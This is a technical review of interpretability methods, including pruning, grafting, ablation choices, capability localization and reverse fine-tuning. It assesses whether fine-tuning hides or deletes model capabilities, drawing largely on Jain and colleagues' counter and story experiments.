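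Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model, on 13 tasks such as recognising sentiment and judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they started with the weights that had changed most and adjusted the mask to lower the task's loss. Copying at most 0.01% of the fine-tuned model's weights, fewer than 8,500, preserved most of its accuracy. With 4,096 training examples per class, average accuracy fell from 92% to 91.3% on single-sentence tasks and from 84.3% to 80.9% on two-sentence tasks.

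This is good evidence that fine-tuning can produce a new behaviour by changing very few weights. But the result depends on how the model was trained. When the team replaced stochastic gradient descent with AdamW, a more common optimizer for transformers, they no longer found small sets of weights that worked well. They found such sets again after adding a penalty for changing weights during fine-tuning.

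Because Jain and colleagues fine-tuned their grammar models with AdamW, these results raise doubts about whether their wrappers were small. Reviving the old skill with a few deletions shows that a small change can disable the wrapper, but the wrapper may be much larger than that change. For example, a wrapper spread over 500 neurons might stop working after losing ten of them.

Grafting in the opposite direction would give a cleaner test of revival than pruning. Researchers could return a few of the fine-tuned model's weights to their pretrained values and leave the rest as they are, which would undo only what fine-tuning had changed. Panigrahi and colleagues show that zero is a poor substitute for a pretrained value. When they kept 90% of the fine-tuned weights and set the others to zero, the model failed at the task unless they retrained it.

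### Controls for the choice of weights

Researchers should choose which neurons to delete using one set of strings and measure accuracy on another. Jain and colleagues don't describe a separate set for scoring. But they generate their strings at random, so the model would rarely see the same string twice, and a few deletions are unlikely to fit the peculiarities of one batch. Trying many deletions and reporting the one with the best test accuracy is a greater risk. To support a claim about a single weight, researchers should choose the weight first and then test it on new strings.

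Researchers also need to know what deleting other neurons would do, but Jain and colleagues report no random deletions. A model of this design has roughly 10,000 rows, so if ten of them formed the wrapper, a random set of 15 would include at least one only about 1.5% of the time. If random deletions brought back the counting of a's as often as the chosen ones did, the wrapper would be fragile, and there would be no reason to think it was in the chosen neurons.

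As a second comparison, researchers should delete other neurons whose weights are about as large as those of the chosen ones. Large weights tend to have high scores, and removing them can disrupt a model regardless of their function. Panigrahi and colleagues made similar comparisons for grafting. The weights they selected worked much better than random weights or the weights that had changed most, especially when they copied very few weights.

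Repeating the scoring on several batches of strings would also help. *MoreauPruner* warns that gradient-based scores are sensitive to small changes in a model's weights, which can make the selection unstable. If different batches led to different sets of neurons, and pruning each set revived the skill, we could conclude that the skill had survived, but not that the wrapper was in one particular set.

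### How pruning can create a function

Deleting weights can also produce an ability that the model never had. Suppose a row with random weights outputs $1.0\,n_a - 0.4\,n_b + 0.7\,n_c$. Deleting the second and third weights leaves $n_a$, so the row now counts a's, although it was never trained to. A wide network has enough random weights to contain many useful combinations.

*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) shows that pruning can produce a capable image classifier even from an untrained network. An algorithm searched a randomly weighted Wide ResNet-50 for good subnetworks without changing any weight values. It found one that matched a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Wider and deeper random networks contained better subnetworks.

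The same is possible in transformers. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) built the layers of a translation model by applying different masks to the same random weights. The model scored 29.45 and 17.29 on two translation benchmarks, measured by BLEU, which compares a translation with human ones on a scale from 0 to 100. With a pretrained embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, the scores rose to 34.14 and 25.24, or 98% and 92% of the scores of trained transformers.

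A successful pruned model is therefore weak evidence of a hidden capability when researchers have searched freely over many weights, because the search itself may have created the capability, as training would. Choosing separately whether to keep each of 3 million weights involves 3 million yes/no decisions. Choosing 15 rows out of 10,000 is equivalent to only about 160 such decisions (160 bits), and the score determines most of that choice. It would be remarkable if so few decisions were enough to build an accurate counter from unrelated parts.

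Jain and colleagues also applied the same pruning method to compiled models fine-tuned on strings without the link, and deleting a single weight gave no comparable gain. If one deletion could easily turn any of these models into a counter of a's, we would expect it to work there too. The comparison isn't perfect, because fine-tuning on those strings may have damaged the old counter.

In the grammar models, other skills are a bigger concern than random weights. A model that can count b's already has much of what it needs to count a's, and pruning a few weights might redirect it to that task. The best control would be a model pretrained to count b's but never a's. If pruning made that model count a's too, reviving the ability through pruning wouldn't show that it had survived fine-tuning.

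*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) applies this kind of control to a method that searches for subnetworks in language models. It runs the same search on the pretrained model and on copies with randomly reset weights, since a good method should succeed on the pretrained model and fail on the copies. It also measures the search's freedom by counting the bits needed to describe the result.

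### What the deleted weights locate

Even in a well-controlled experiment, pruning that revives a capability identifies only the part that was blocking it. In the example where a model outputs $n_a + s$, deleting $s$ restores the count, but $s$ isn't used to count a's, so the model didn't store the capability in that weight.

Jain and colleagues describe a more direct kind of blocking in models that could already count both letters. After they fine-tuned these models at the highest learning rate on strings without the link, pruning partly restored the counting of a's. They conclude that fine-tuning had added an "inhibitor", a wrapper that prevents the model from using its old skill. They saw this mainly in models pretrained for 200,000 steps, the longest period they tested. The recovery may have been only partial because fine-tuning also damaged the counter, or because pruning missed some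 of the inhibitor.

In either case, the revived skill doesn't need the pruned neurons, because the model counts a's without them. The counter could be anywhere in the remaining 99.9% of the weights.

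## Removing components to show that a capability depends on them

Pruning can also show which parts a capability needs. Researchers remove part of a working model and check whether this breaks the capability but leaves others intact. If a model that counts a's gives the wrong number without a certain attention head, its answer depended on that head. But removing almost any large part of a model does some damage, so the result means little unless it is compared with the effect of removing other parts. The result also depends on what replaces the removed part.

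### What replaces the missing part

To remove an attention head, researchers have to choose a replacement for its output, because later layers always receive some value from it. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares several choices. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on another input drawn at random.

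The compiled counter shows how different these can be. Its main head outputs $x = 1/(1+w)$, where $w$ is the number of a's, and the next MLP recovers $w$ from $x$. Suppose that the reference set contains equal numbers of strings with one *a* and strings with four. For *babcab*, which has two a's, the replacements are:

| Replacement | Value of $x$ | Matching number of a's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 2 |
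| Zero | 0 | No possible string |
| Mean | 0.35 | About 1.9 |
| Output from a string with four a's | 0.20 | 4 |

Zero ablation assumes that zero represents "no contribution". Here, zero would represent infinitely many a's, a value the MLP never normally receives. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing even an irrelevant component can disrupt later components that the task needs, because they all read from the same residual stream.

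Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average across inputs, so it removes only the part that varies. Using it therefore assumes that the constant part doesn't matter. For example, mean ablation would not change a wrapper that always adds one, because its average output is also one, whereas zeroing the output would remove the wrapper's effect.

Resampling uses only values that the component produces itself, but these carry information about another input, so a wrong answer may come from that information as well as from the removal of the original. Optimal ablation, the method named in the 2024 paper's title, starts from the mean and adjusts the constant to minimize the model's loss. Any remaining damage is then unlikely to come from a poor choice of constant.

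Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these choices on one scale. They gave models pairs of statements that differ only in whether they are true. If a component's activation is $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, replacing it with $v$ gives a dose of:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps in the partner's value. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. Replacing both values with 4 removes the difference. Zeroing them gives a dose of −4 on the true statement, which pushes the activation far past the value for "false", and 4 on the false statement, which exaggerates the existing signal. Mean ablation is roughly neutral on average, but individual pairs can get large doses when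 their two activations are close.

The choice between zero and mean ablation matters less when a component's average output is near zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the damage from the two methods across seven language models. The correlation was at least 0.988 in five models, whose average activations were close to zero, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose average activations often weren't close to zero.

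Researchers can also zero weights instead of outputs. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), replacing weights with the average of their matrix had nearly the same effect as zeroing them, because that average was close to zero.

### Zeroing the weights that matter for code

Kum and colleagues used weight deletion to look for the parts of a model that it needs for programming. They scored each weight $w$ on a collection of code:

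$$I_{\text{code}}(w) = \sum_{d} \left| w \sum_{x \in d} g_x \right|$$

Here $g_x$ is the gradient of the next-token loss on example $x$, and $d$ runs over ten programming languages. The team left out Python because HumanEval tests it. They calculated the same score on Wikipedia articles in six human languages, then selected the weights in the top $k$ percent for code that weren't also in the top $k$ percent for Wikipedia:

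$$R = \mathrm{top}_k(I_{\text{code}}) \setminus \mathrm{top}_k(I_{\text{text}})$$

Because this score is an absolute value, it picks weights whose deletion should have a large effect in either direction, whereas the signed score used for revival picks only weights whose deletion should help. Some of the selected weights may therefore be making the model worse at code. Only testing the model after deletion can show that it needs the set as a whole.

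At $k = 0.5\%$, the region contains about 24 million weights in both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and about 10 million in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. As a control, the team zeroed the same number of weights in each matrix, choosing weights outside the region with a similar spread of sizes. This accounts for the number of weights zeroed and for the tendency of large weights to matter more.

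The table gives the percentage of correct answers on HumanEval, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage). The last column is the difference between the control and region scores, divided by the original score. Li and Subramani (2026) use this measure of necessity in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*

| Model | Test | Before | Region zeroed | Control zeroed | Loss beyond control |
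|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Code | 62.8 | 0 | 59.8 | 95% |
| | Mathematics | 81.5 | 18.0 | 74.5 | 69% |
| | Continuations | 78.6 | 68.4 | 77.8 | 12% |
| Mistral-7B | Code | 38.4 | 0 | 32.3 | 84% |
| | Mathematics | 54.0 | 32.0 | 39.0 | 13% |
| | Continuations | 82.4 | 80.8 | 80.4 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Code | 48.8 | 0 | 47.0 | 96% |
| | Mathematics | 68.5 | 55.5 | 63.5 | 12% |
| | Continuations | 69.2 | 67.4 | 66.6 | −1% |

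All three models depend on these weights to write working programs. Removing them has a much more varied effect on mathematics. Mistral's score falls by 22 points, but it also falls by 15 in the control. In the larger Llama model, the weights are almost as important for mathematics as for code. Removing them also makes that model more uncertain about the next token in Wikipedia text. Its perplexity, which measures this uncertainty, rises from 8.3 to 15.3, compared with 9.4 in the control.

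A model can score zero on HumanEval and still have some ability to code. A program passes only if it runs and gives the right results, so a model that made one syntax error in every program would score zero.

The tests also differ in format. Code and mathematics require the model to write a long, exact answer, while in HellaSwag it only chooses between options. A region that helped with any long, exact answer would produce much the same pattern in the larger Llama model. Excluding the weights that matter for Wikipedia doesn't rule out this explanation, because predicting an article rarely requires such precision. Kum and colleagues extracted regions only for code. A good further control would be to extract a region for mathematics in the same way and test whether zeroing it did less harm to code.

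Each figure comes from a single run, and some of the smaller differences look like noise. In the larger Llama model, the mathematics score fell to 40.5% at $k = 0.1\%$ but only to 47.5% at $k = 0.25\%$, even though the second region contains more weights. The loss of all coding ability in three models is much too large to be noise.

### The same weights after compression

Kum and colleagues then tested whether the region still mattered after changes that developers often make before releasing a model. They applied seven methods to each of three models, which gave 21 pairs of a reference model and a changed one. Three of the methods were forms of quantization, which stores weights at lower precision (here 4 bits), and three were forms of pruning, each of which removed 30% of the weights. The seventh was LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that learns a small correction to each weight matrix.

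The region was located in the reference model, and the same positions were zeroed in the changed model. HumanEval scores fell to zero or close to it in all 21 pairs, whereas models with a matched control zeroed kept between 61% and 115% of their scores. The pruning methods had already removed at most 3.4% of the region, so that earlier pruning can't explain the loss.

But when the team searched for the region again in each changed model, they recovered a median of about 60% of the original weights, with individual pairs ranging from 22.4% to 73.0%. Repeating the search in an unchanged model with different examples recovered at least 92.7% on average, so sampling error explains little of the difference.

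To see which weights mattered, they separately zeroed the weights that both searches had found, those that only the first had found, and those that only the second had found. Zeroing the shared weights did the most damage in 20 of the 21 pairs, even though they were the smallest of the three sets in six of those 20. The exception was the larger Llama model after pruning by weight size, where the two searches agreed least. Zeroing the shared weights lowered its HumanEval score from 53.0% to 22.6%, but zeroing those that only the second search had found lowered it to 6.1%. Zeroing the shared weights brought the score to zero in only four pairs.

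The old region still mattered after quantization, which is unsurprising because a quantized weight is a rounded version of the original and has the same role. Rounding could also explain why the second search found different weights. The score multiplies each weight by its gradient, so changing a weight can change its rank even if its role stays the same. A partly different list is therefore weak evidence that the capability has moved.

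The LoRA results are weaker evidence of persistence than they seem, because they don't follow one model through adaptation. Kum and colleagues trained each LoRA model separately from its fully fine-tuned reference model, starting from the same weights. The comparison therefore shows only that two similar models depend on many of the same weights. The team also tested each compression method at only one strength, and heavier pruning might give different results.

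### Finding the heads a task needs

An attention head is a much larger unit than a weight, and a model has few enough heads to test each one. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) searches for the five heads that matter most for a task. The obvious method is to remove each head in turn, keep the most damaging removal, and repeat until five heads are removed. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so this takes 5,120 evaluations.

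Compressed sensing, a technique from signal processing, needs far fewer if only a small number of heads matter. It removes many heads at once and works out afterwards which ones were responsible for the damage:

1. Choose a random set of heads, usually 1 to 5% of the total, and zero their outputs.
2. Measure the model's accuracy on a small sample of the task, such as 100 mathematics problems.
3. Repeat this 100 to 400 times, removing each head about equally often.
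4. Fit a linear model that predicts accuracy from which heads were missing.
5. Select the five heads with the most negative coefficients.

Let $y$ be the list of $M$ accuracies, and let $\Phi$ be a table with a row for each trial and a 1 for each missing head. The fourth step, a form of regression called Lasso, solves:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\ \frac{1}{2M}\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert_1$$

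Here $x$ contains the estimated effect of each head and $\beta_0$ is the accuracy with no heads removed. The second term penalises the total size of the effects, which pushes most of them to zero. On GSM8K, removing the heads that this method found in 100 evaluations lowered accuracy by 48.4 points, compared with 55.4 points for the heads from the full search.

The next table shows the average drop in score, in percentage points, after removing five heads. The columns for other tests give the average over four benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning.

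| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, task | Llama-3.1-8B, other tests | Qwen-2.5-7B, task | Qwen-2.5-7B, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40.6 | 1.0 | 60.5 | 1.0 |
| Python programming | 11.7 | 0.7 | 34.9 | 3.7 |
| Swearing | 80.0 | 0.5 | 61.2 | 0.3 |
| Rhyming | 18.3 | 2.7 | 27.7 | 3.6 |

Removing five random heads from the Llama model lowered its GSM8K score by 6 points on average. Mean ablation of the selected heads lowered it by 36.3 points, so the result doesn't depend on setting the heads' outputs to zero.

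The mathematics result is the most convincing. Removing heads chosen on GSM8K lowered accuracy on a separate set of arithmetic questions by 60.2 points. Those questions are multiple choice, like the general benchmarks, so the heads can't just be helping the model write long answers. Two of the heads account for most of the loss on GSM8K, and earlier researchers had found that these two attend to the first and second numbers in a sum.

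The figures for swearing are less reliable because the test has only 12 prompts, and the team used half of them to choose the heads before reporting results on all 12. The other final scores also come from full datasets, which apparently include the examples used for selection, but this should matter little for a large test like GSM8K.

The search is also fairly rough. With 100 trials that each remove 2% of the heads, every head is removed only about twice. On average, the search found only a third of the five heads with the largest effects when removed one at a time. With 300 trials, it found about half.

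The linear model assumes that the effects of missing heads add up, which makes redundant heads especially hard to find. If either of two heads can do a job, accuracy falls only when both are missing. With these settings, there is about a 4% chance that at least one of the 100 trials removes both, so the method would almost always miss the pair, however important the job is.

Bair and colleagues describe the attention heads they selected as necessary but not sufficient for the task. When they kept those heads and removed most of the others, the model performed poorly.

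### When removal makes a model better

Removing a head can also raise a model's score. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, searched for such heads in three models with about 3 billion parameters each. For each task, they removed one head at a time and kept the ten heads whose removal gave the best results. They then tried removing all 175 combinations of one to three of these heads and selected the best.

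With that many options, the best-scoring one will probably look better than it is. Nguyen and colleagues therefore did the whole search on one set of questions, then measured the effect of their choice on a separate set. Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of model and task. The largest gain was SmolLM3's in arithmetic, from 70.4% to 83.5%. Llama-3.2-3B improved from 68.0% to 74.3% on the same task. Most other gains were between one and three points, and some could easily be due to chance. SmolLM3's gain in programming, for example, was 8 more correct answers out of 500. But gains in all 12 combinations would be unlikely if the search had found only noise.

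The same paper offers a possible explanation in a toy model trained on two tasks that disagree about one feature of the input. Task A should ignore the feature, so its ideal weight is 0. Task B needs a weight of $a$. The model must use the same weight $w$ for both, and its total error from this feature is:

$$w^2 + (w - a)^2$$

The error is smallest at $w = a/2$, where each task has an error of $a^2/4$. Nguyen and colleagues prove that training from small random weights concentrates each feature in one of the model's three heads. If the head with the disputed feature contains no other feature, removing it sets $w$ to 0, which eliminates the error on task A and raises the error on task B to $a^2$. The other two features each end up in a different head from the disputed one with probability 2/3, so the disputed feature has a head to itself in $(2/3)^2 = 4/9$ of training runs.

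The large models may work differently. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how removing these heads affected performance on other tasks, so we can't tell whether the models got worse at something else when they got better at arithmetic.

These results also provide a baseline for the pruning experiments that revived hidden skills. Removing a few parts can improve a task even when no later fine-tuning has hidden anything, so a small gain after pruning is poor evidence of a wrapper. Jain and colleagues' gain of more than 60 points in the compiled model is far larger than any gain in these results, though the models are too different to compare directly.

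### Parts that many tasks need

A matched control shows that a component matters more than an arbitrary one of the same size, but other tasks may need it just as much. Bair and colleagues found a few heads that several tasks need, mostly in the first two layers. Without one of them, Llama-3.1-8B lost 81 points on mathematics, 63 on code and 38 on the general benchmarks. It often repeated itself, and on one of the two programming tests it kept giving the same prime-checking function, whatever the question. The team removed these "universal" heads from their lists before measuring the effects on individual tasks, so the small losses on other tests partly result from this filtering.

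Whether a part looks specific to one capability also depends on which other tasks researchers test. In two smaller Llama models, removing a single head reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but barely affected three general benchmarks. Accuracy also fell to about the level of guessing on MMLU, a broad exam whose questions have a very similar format. Bair and colleagues suspect that the head helps with that kind of question whatever the subject. Without the MMLU result, the head might have seemed to store dangerous knowledge.

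Li and Subramani tested specificity more directly by removing the components selected for one task and measuring how much this hurt performance on the others. They used five models and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each example, they estimated which 10% of heads and MLP blocks had the most effect on the answer. They selected a component for a task if it was in this top 10% for at least half of the task's examples.

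For most tasks, removing the task's own set of components did more harm than the usual control, removing a random set of the same size and composition. But the sets were barely specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own set lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the sets for other tasks. The difference was 5.4 points with a second method of estimating effects.

Sets of individual MLP neurons were much more specific to the task, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points. However, only about 4% of the neurons selected for a typical example were also in the task's set, so the neurons that matter for the task are a small part of what the model uses to answer any one question.

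These results are compatible with those of Bair and colleagues, who removed only five heads and no MLPs, whereas 14 of the 17 components that Li and Subramani selected for all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B were MLP blocks. Addition was also an exception in Li and Subramani's study, where removing components in addition's set but not in another task's made the models lose 95% of their accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on other tasks.

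### Backups and counterweights

A component can be important even if removing it changes little. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed an attention layer from a language model, another attention layer often had a larger effect on the output and made up for part of the loss. Earlier work on GPT-2 Small found "backup heads" that behave similarly. Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair.

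*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures self-repair by comparing how much a head directly adds to the correct token's score with how much the score drops when the head is removed. If a head directly adds 0.5 but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3.

This could happen because a backup starts to add 0.3 once the head is gone. Or another component may have been subtracting 0.3 all along in response to the head, and stopped when it no longer received the head's signal. Ahmad and colleagues call the second kind of component a counterweight. Removing the head completely gives the same result in both cases, so they changed the strength of the signal in steps. They found that many components' contributions to the correct answer followed a straight line:

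$$E(\lambda) = c + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the dose, $c$ is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the signal, and $\gamma$ is negative for a counterweight. With $c = 0$ and $\gamma = -0.3$, the component subtracts 0.3 in the intact model, 0.15 when the signal is at half strength, and nothing when the signal is gone. The contribution of a backup that switched on only when needed would instead stay flat until the signal became weak enough.

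Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components that came after the neurons carrying most of the true/false signal in four language models. Of these, 52 were counterweights, 16 reinforced the signal, and 13 had no reliable slope. These proportions may not apply more widely, because the team chose components linked to words about truth and falsity. Nearly all the evidence comes from one true/false task, although seven of the ten heads they could test on a different task in GPT-2 Small were also counterweights. Real backups may still exist elsewhere.

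Whether another component acts as a backup or a counterweight, removing the head lowers the model's score by less than the head's direct contribution. If there is a backup, removing both components should lower the score much more than removing either alone. Removing a counterweight from the intact model should raise the score, which would also explain why deleting some heads improves performance on a task.

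### Necessary parts and places to edit

Removing a part can cause a large, specific loss even if that part didn't store the capability. The second block of the compiled counter computes the number of a's, and a head in the third block copies that number to the output. Without that head, the model would give the wrong answer for almost every string, but the count would still be in the residual stream after the second block. The model would still have the capability by Jain and colleagues' definition, which requires only that some layer has a correct linear readout. Running a probe after each removal would help distinguish a part that computes the answer from one that only passes it on.

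Knowing which part a model uses also helps little in deciding which part to change. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested this with causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a fact so that the model can't recall the fact, then restores the original activations layer by layer to see which layers bring the answer back. If those layers store the fact, editing them should work best. The researchers first predicted each edit's success from the choice of layer alone. Adding the tracing result for that fact explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in success. The tracing results were no more useful for edits to five layers at once.

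The counter illustrates one possible reason for this. We could make its answers one higher by changing the final step, without changing the block that does the counting. Tracing might correctly identify the counting block, but an edit to a later step can override its result.

More recent studies also give reasons for caution about editing. Li and Subramani consider their results consistent with the earlier finding, since changing a component that many tasks share is likely to affect them all. Kum and colleagues call their regions effective targets for intervention, but they tested only deletion. Deleting any step that a capability needs will break it, so their result doesn't show that editing these regions could change what the model does while leaving the other steps working.

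## Reverse fine-tuning and the speed of relearning

Pruning can revive a hidden capability only if deleting a few weights disables whatever hides it. Reverse fine-tuning can work even when many weights must change, because researchers train the whole model on its old task again. If the model still contains most of its old counter, it should relearn to count a's sooner than a model that never could count them.

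### The procedure

Jain and colleagues proposed the method and abbreviate it to reFT. (Representation Fine-Tuning, an unrelated technique, has the same abbreviation.) If A is the old task and B is the new one, the full test is:

1. Pretrain a model on data that includes A.
2. Fine-tune it on B and check that it now does badly at A.
3. Train it on A again, at a lower learning rate than in step 2, and record its accuracy along the way.
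4. Train a comparison model that never learned A on the same data.
5. Compare how many steps each model needs to reach the same accuracy.

The low learning rate in step 3 limits how much the model can change. With AdamW, the optimizer for the grammar models, one step usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate. A thousand steps at 0.00001 can move a weight by up to about 0.01, whereas 10,000 steps of fine-tuning at 0.0001 could have moved it by up to 1. If the old skill returns after such small changes, the model probably didn't have to build it again.

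A low learning rate also preserves what is left of the skill. When Jain and colleagues retrained a compiled model, its accuracy after about 1,000 steps was lower at a learning rate of 0.01 than at 0.001. They suggest that the higher rate forced the model to learn the task from scratch.

The paper argues that if a skill returns within a few steps, fine-tuning can't have changed it much. It cites earlier work on how quickly models adapt as a way to formalize this argument, but doesn't give a derivation. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the comparison model.

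### Choosing a comparison model

Jain and colleagues used three kinds of comparison model:

| Comparison model | What it shares with the fine-tuned model | What else could explain a difference in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Starts untrained and learns A | The architecture and the data for A | Anything learned before reverse fine-tuning |
| Learns B, then A | Also the skills that B requires | Other pretraining tasks that resemble A |
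| Pretrains on data without A, then learns A | Also the rest of the pretraining data | The effects of fine-tuning on B |

An untrained network is a weak baseline for relearning speed because it has to learn what a request looks like, where the string begins and how to produce an answer. The fine-tuned model has already learned all this, so if it learns faster, that shows only that earlier training helped.

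The model that learns B first already has these general skills. In the counting experiments, Jain and colleagues trained this model from scratch to count b's before teaching it to count a's. But they don't say whether it also learned the other tasks in the usual pretraining mix, such as finding the sixth *a*. If it didn't, the fine-tuned model had much more practice both at counting a's and at working with them in general.

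Filtering A out of the pretraining data, as was done for the story model, gives the closest match. An even closer control would also be fine-tuned on B before learning A. Otherwise, fine-tuning itself might speed up or slow down later learning in one model but not the other.

### Relearning to count

The comparison model that had learned to count b's needed about 4,500 steps to count a's perfectly, and did so only at the higher of the two learning rates that Jain and colleagues used for reverse fine-tuning.

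Models that had often counted b's in pretraining, and so had a strongly relevant capability, counted a's well again after 100 to 1,000 steps. The model that had rarely counted b's, and so had a weakly relevant capability, took about 3,000.

Some of the fastest recoveries mean little, because the model had hardly lost the skill. After fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.0001 on strings without the link between the two counts, the model with the 10% prior still counted a's with 92.6% accuracy. For the other combinations of prior and fully linked or unlinked data, accuracy had fallen much further, to between 9.5% and 19%.

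The gap is much smaller in the weakly relevant case, where the control took only one and a half times as long. Jain and colleagues don't report how much the number of steps varies between training runs. If repeated runs differed by a thousand steps or more, this gap could easily be due to chance. The result at the lower learning rate is better evidence, since the fine-tuned models could relearn the task at that rate and the control could not.

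The control also shows why pretraining time is a poor standard of comparison. A model that had never counted a's learned to do so in 4,500 steps, so relearning in 3,000 took only a third fewer steps. Relearning looks extremely fast when compared with the 200,000 steps for which the original model trained.

In the weakly relevant case, models relearned faster if their fine-tuning strings had the link. We would expect this if the models had learned to count a's and add one, because they would only have to unlearn the last step. The old skill also returned in models pretrained for different lengths of time, including 50,000 steps.

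A harder test used the models that Jain and colleagues had trained to answer with the number of b's when asked for the number of a's. These models relearned the right answer about as quickly as the ordinary fine-tuned models, and faster than the untrained network or the model that had first learned to count b's. This held even for the lowest prior, where relearning was slowest.

But the wrong answers followed a simple rule. When asked to count a's, a model could produce them by using its existing counter for b's, leaving its counter for a's unchanged. Reverse fine-tuning would then only have to restore the connection to the counter for a's. Training on such wrong answers puts pressure on the model to stop using the old skill but no particular pressure to erase it.

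### The compiled counter

The compiled models recovered in some conditions and failed in others. The table shows models that Jain and colleagues had fine-tuned to count b's at a rate of 0.01. Before reverse fine-tuning, none of them scored above 7.1% at counting a's on strings without the link. Their scores on such strings afterwards were:

| Fine-tuning strings with the link | Retrained at 0.001 | Retrained at 0.0001 |
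|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| 20% | 42.9% | 26.2% |
| 50% | 85.7% | 26.1% |
| 60% | 97.3% | 27.8% |
| 80% | 95.5% | 76.8% |
| 90% | 68.8% | 80.9% |
| All | 98.6% | 96.8% |

An extremely small learning rate revived the compiled skill in the first and last rows but not for most of the mixtures, although Jain and colleagues write that even such a rate is enough. The counter may still have been present where revival failed, because a learning rate of 0.0001 may have been too low to undo the changes in the available time.

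The first row contains the most convincing result. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the original compiled model, which counted a's, could not learn to count b's, reaching only 28.7% after fine-tuning on strings without the link. But a model that had already switched to counting b's could switch back to a's at the same rate and reach 98.5%, so it must have kept something specific to counting a's.

When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned models at a learning rate of 0.1, however, retraining them at 0.001 did not revive the counter. They conclude that the high rate had damaged the original capability. Their evidence comes from attention maps on three strings, and attention maps are a poor guide to what a model can do. They give no accuracies for this case. Still, pruning also failed to revive models fine-tuned at 0.1, which is consistent with their conclusion.

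The grammar models did recover after fine-tuning at the highest learning rate used for them, but that rate was 0.0001 and the optimizer was different, so we can't name a single learning rate above which fine-tuning deletes capabilities. The compiled models do show that fine-tuning can delete a skill rather than just hide it, even in a three-block counter.

### Relearning to write twists

For the stories, Jain and colleagues retrained each model on stories that all had twists. They then asked for stories with a twist and had the GPT-3.5 classifier judge the results. The control had seen no stories with twists in pretraining. These are the percentages of stories that the classifier judged to have a twist:

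| Earlier fine-tuning | At the start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, higher rate | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Randomisation, higher rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Mix and match, higher rate | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Filtering, lower rate | 69% | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| Randomisation, lower rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Mix and match, lower rate | 50% | 81% | 62% | 81% |
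| None (control) | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

After 30 steps, the six fine-tuned models wrote twists in an average of 73% of their stories, compared with 31% for the control. But four of the six started well ahead of the control. The model with filtering at the higher rate started at 44%, a level the control took 300 steps to reach.

The two models with randomisation make a fairer comparison because they also started at 12%. After 30 steps they were at 56% and 44%, compared with 31% for the control, and after 300 steps they were at 69% and 81%, compared with 44%. The control had caught up by 3,000 steps. Its final 81% matched or exceeded the scores of four of the six fine-tuned models, so only the early part of the curves provides evidence that the capability survived.

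That part may depend on very few stories. Like the starting scores, all the later percentages except 82% match a whole number out of 16 after rounding. Only 17 of the 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100 do, so this is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Jain and colleagues don't state a sample size for these figures, but most of them seem to come from 16 stories each.

If so, the 81% and 44% at 300 steps are 13 and 7 stories. Two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about 7% of the time. At 30 steps, the randomisation model with the lower rate was only two stories ahead of the control. The drop from 88% to 50% in one of the other rows also looks like noise, since more training on twists shouldn't make a model worse at writing them. The overall pattern is still informative because all six fine-tuned models were ahead of the control at both 30 and 300 steps.

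The classifier classified only 92% of test stories correctly. If it has the same error rate on both kinds of story, its mistakes shrink every measured difference between models to 84% of its true size, so they would tend to hide a gap between the fine-tuned models and the control rather than create one.

Jain and colleagues also measured the models' loss on stories with twists, which doesn't depend on the classifier or on a few generated stories. The fine-tuned models' loss fell quickly, within 30 to 300 steps, while the control's loss never got as low. This supports the view that the fine-tuned models kept something useful. But loss covers every word of a story. A model that has seen many stories with twists may also predict their ordinary sentences better, so a lower loss may not reflect more skill with the twist itself.

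### Other reasons for fast relearning

A model that relearns a task quickly may have kept only some of the abilities the task requires. To count a's, it needs to recognise the letter, limit the count to the last 40 positions, add up what it finds and output a number. Fine-tuning on b's creates no pressure to remove most of these abilities, because counting b's uses them too. If the model lost only the ability to recognise a's as the letter to count, it would no longer have the complete capability, but it would have little to relearn.

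The strongly relevant models could have an advantage here. The model with the 30% prior had learned to count three letters, which may have led it to develop a general counter that takes the letter as an input. The control had learned to count only b's, so nothing in its training favored a general counter. A better control would learn to count b's and c's but never a's.

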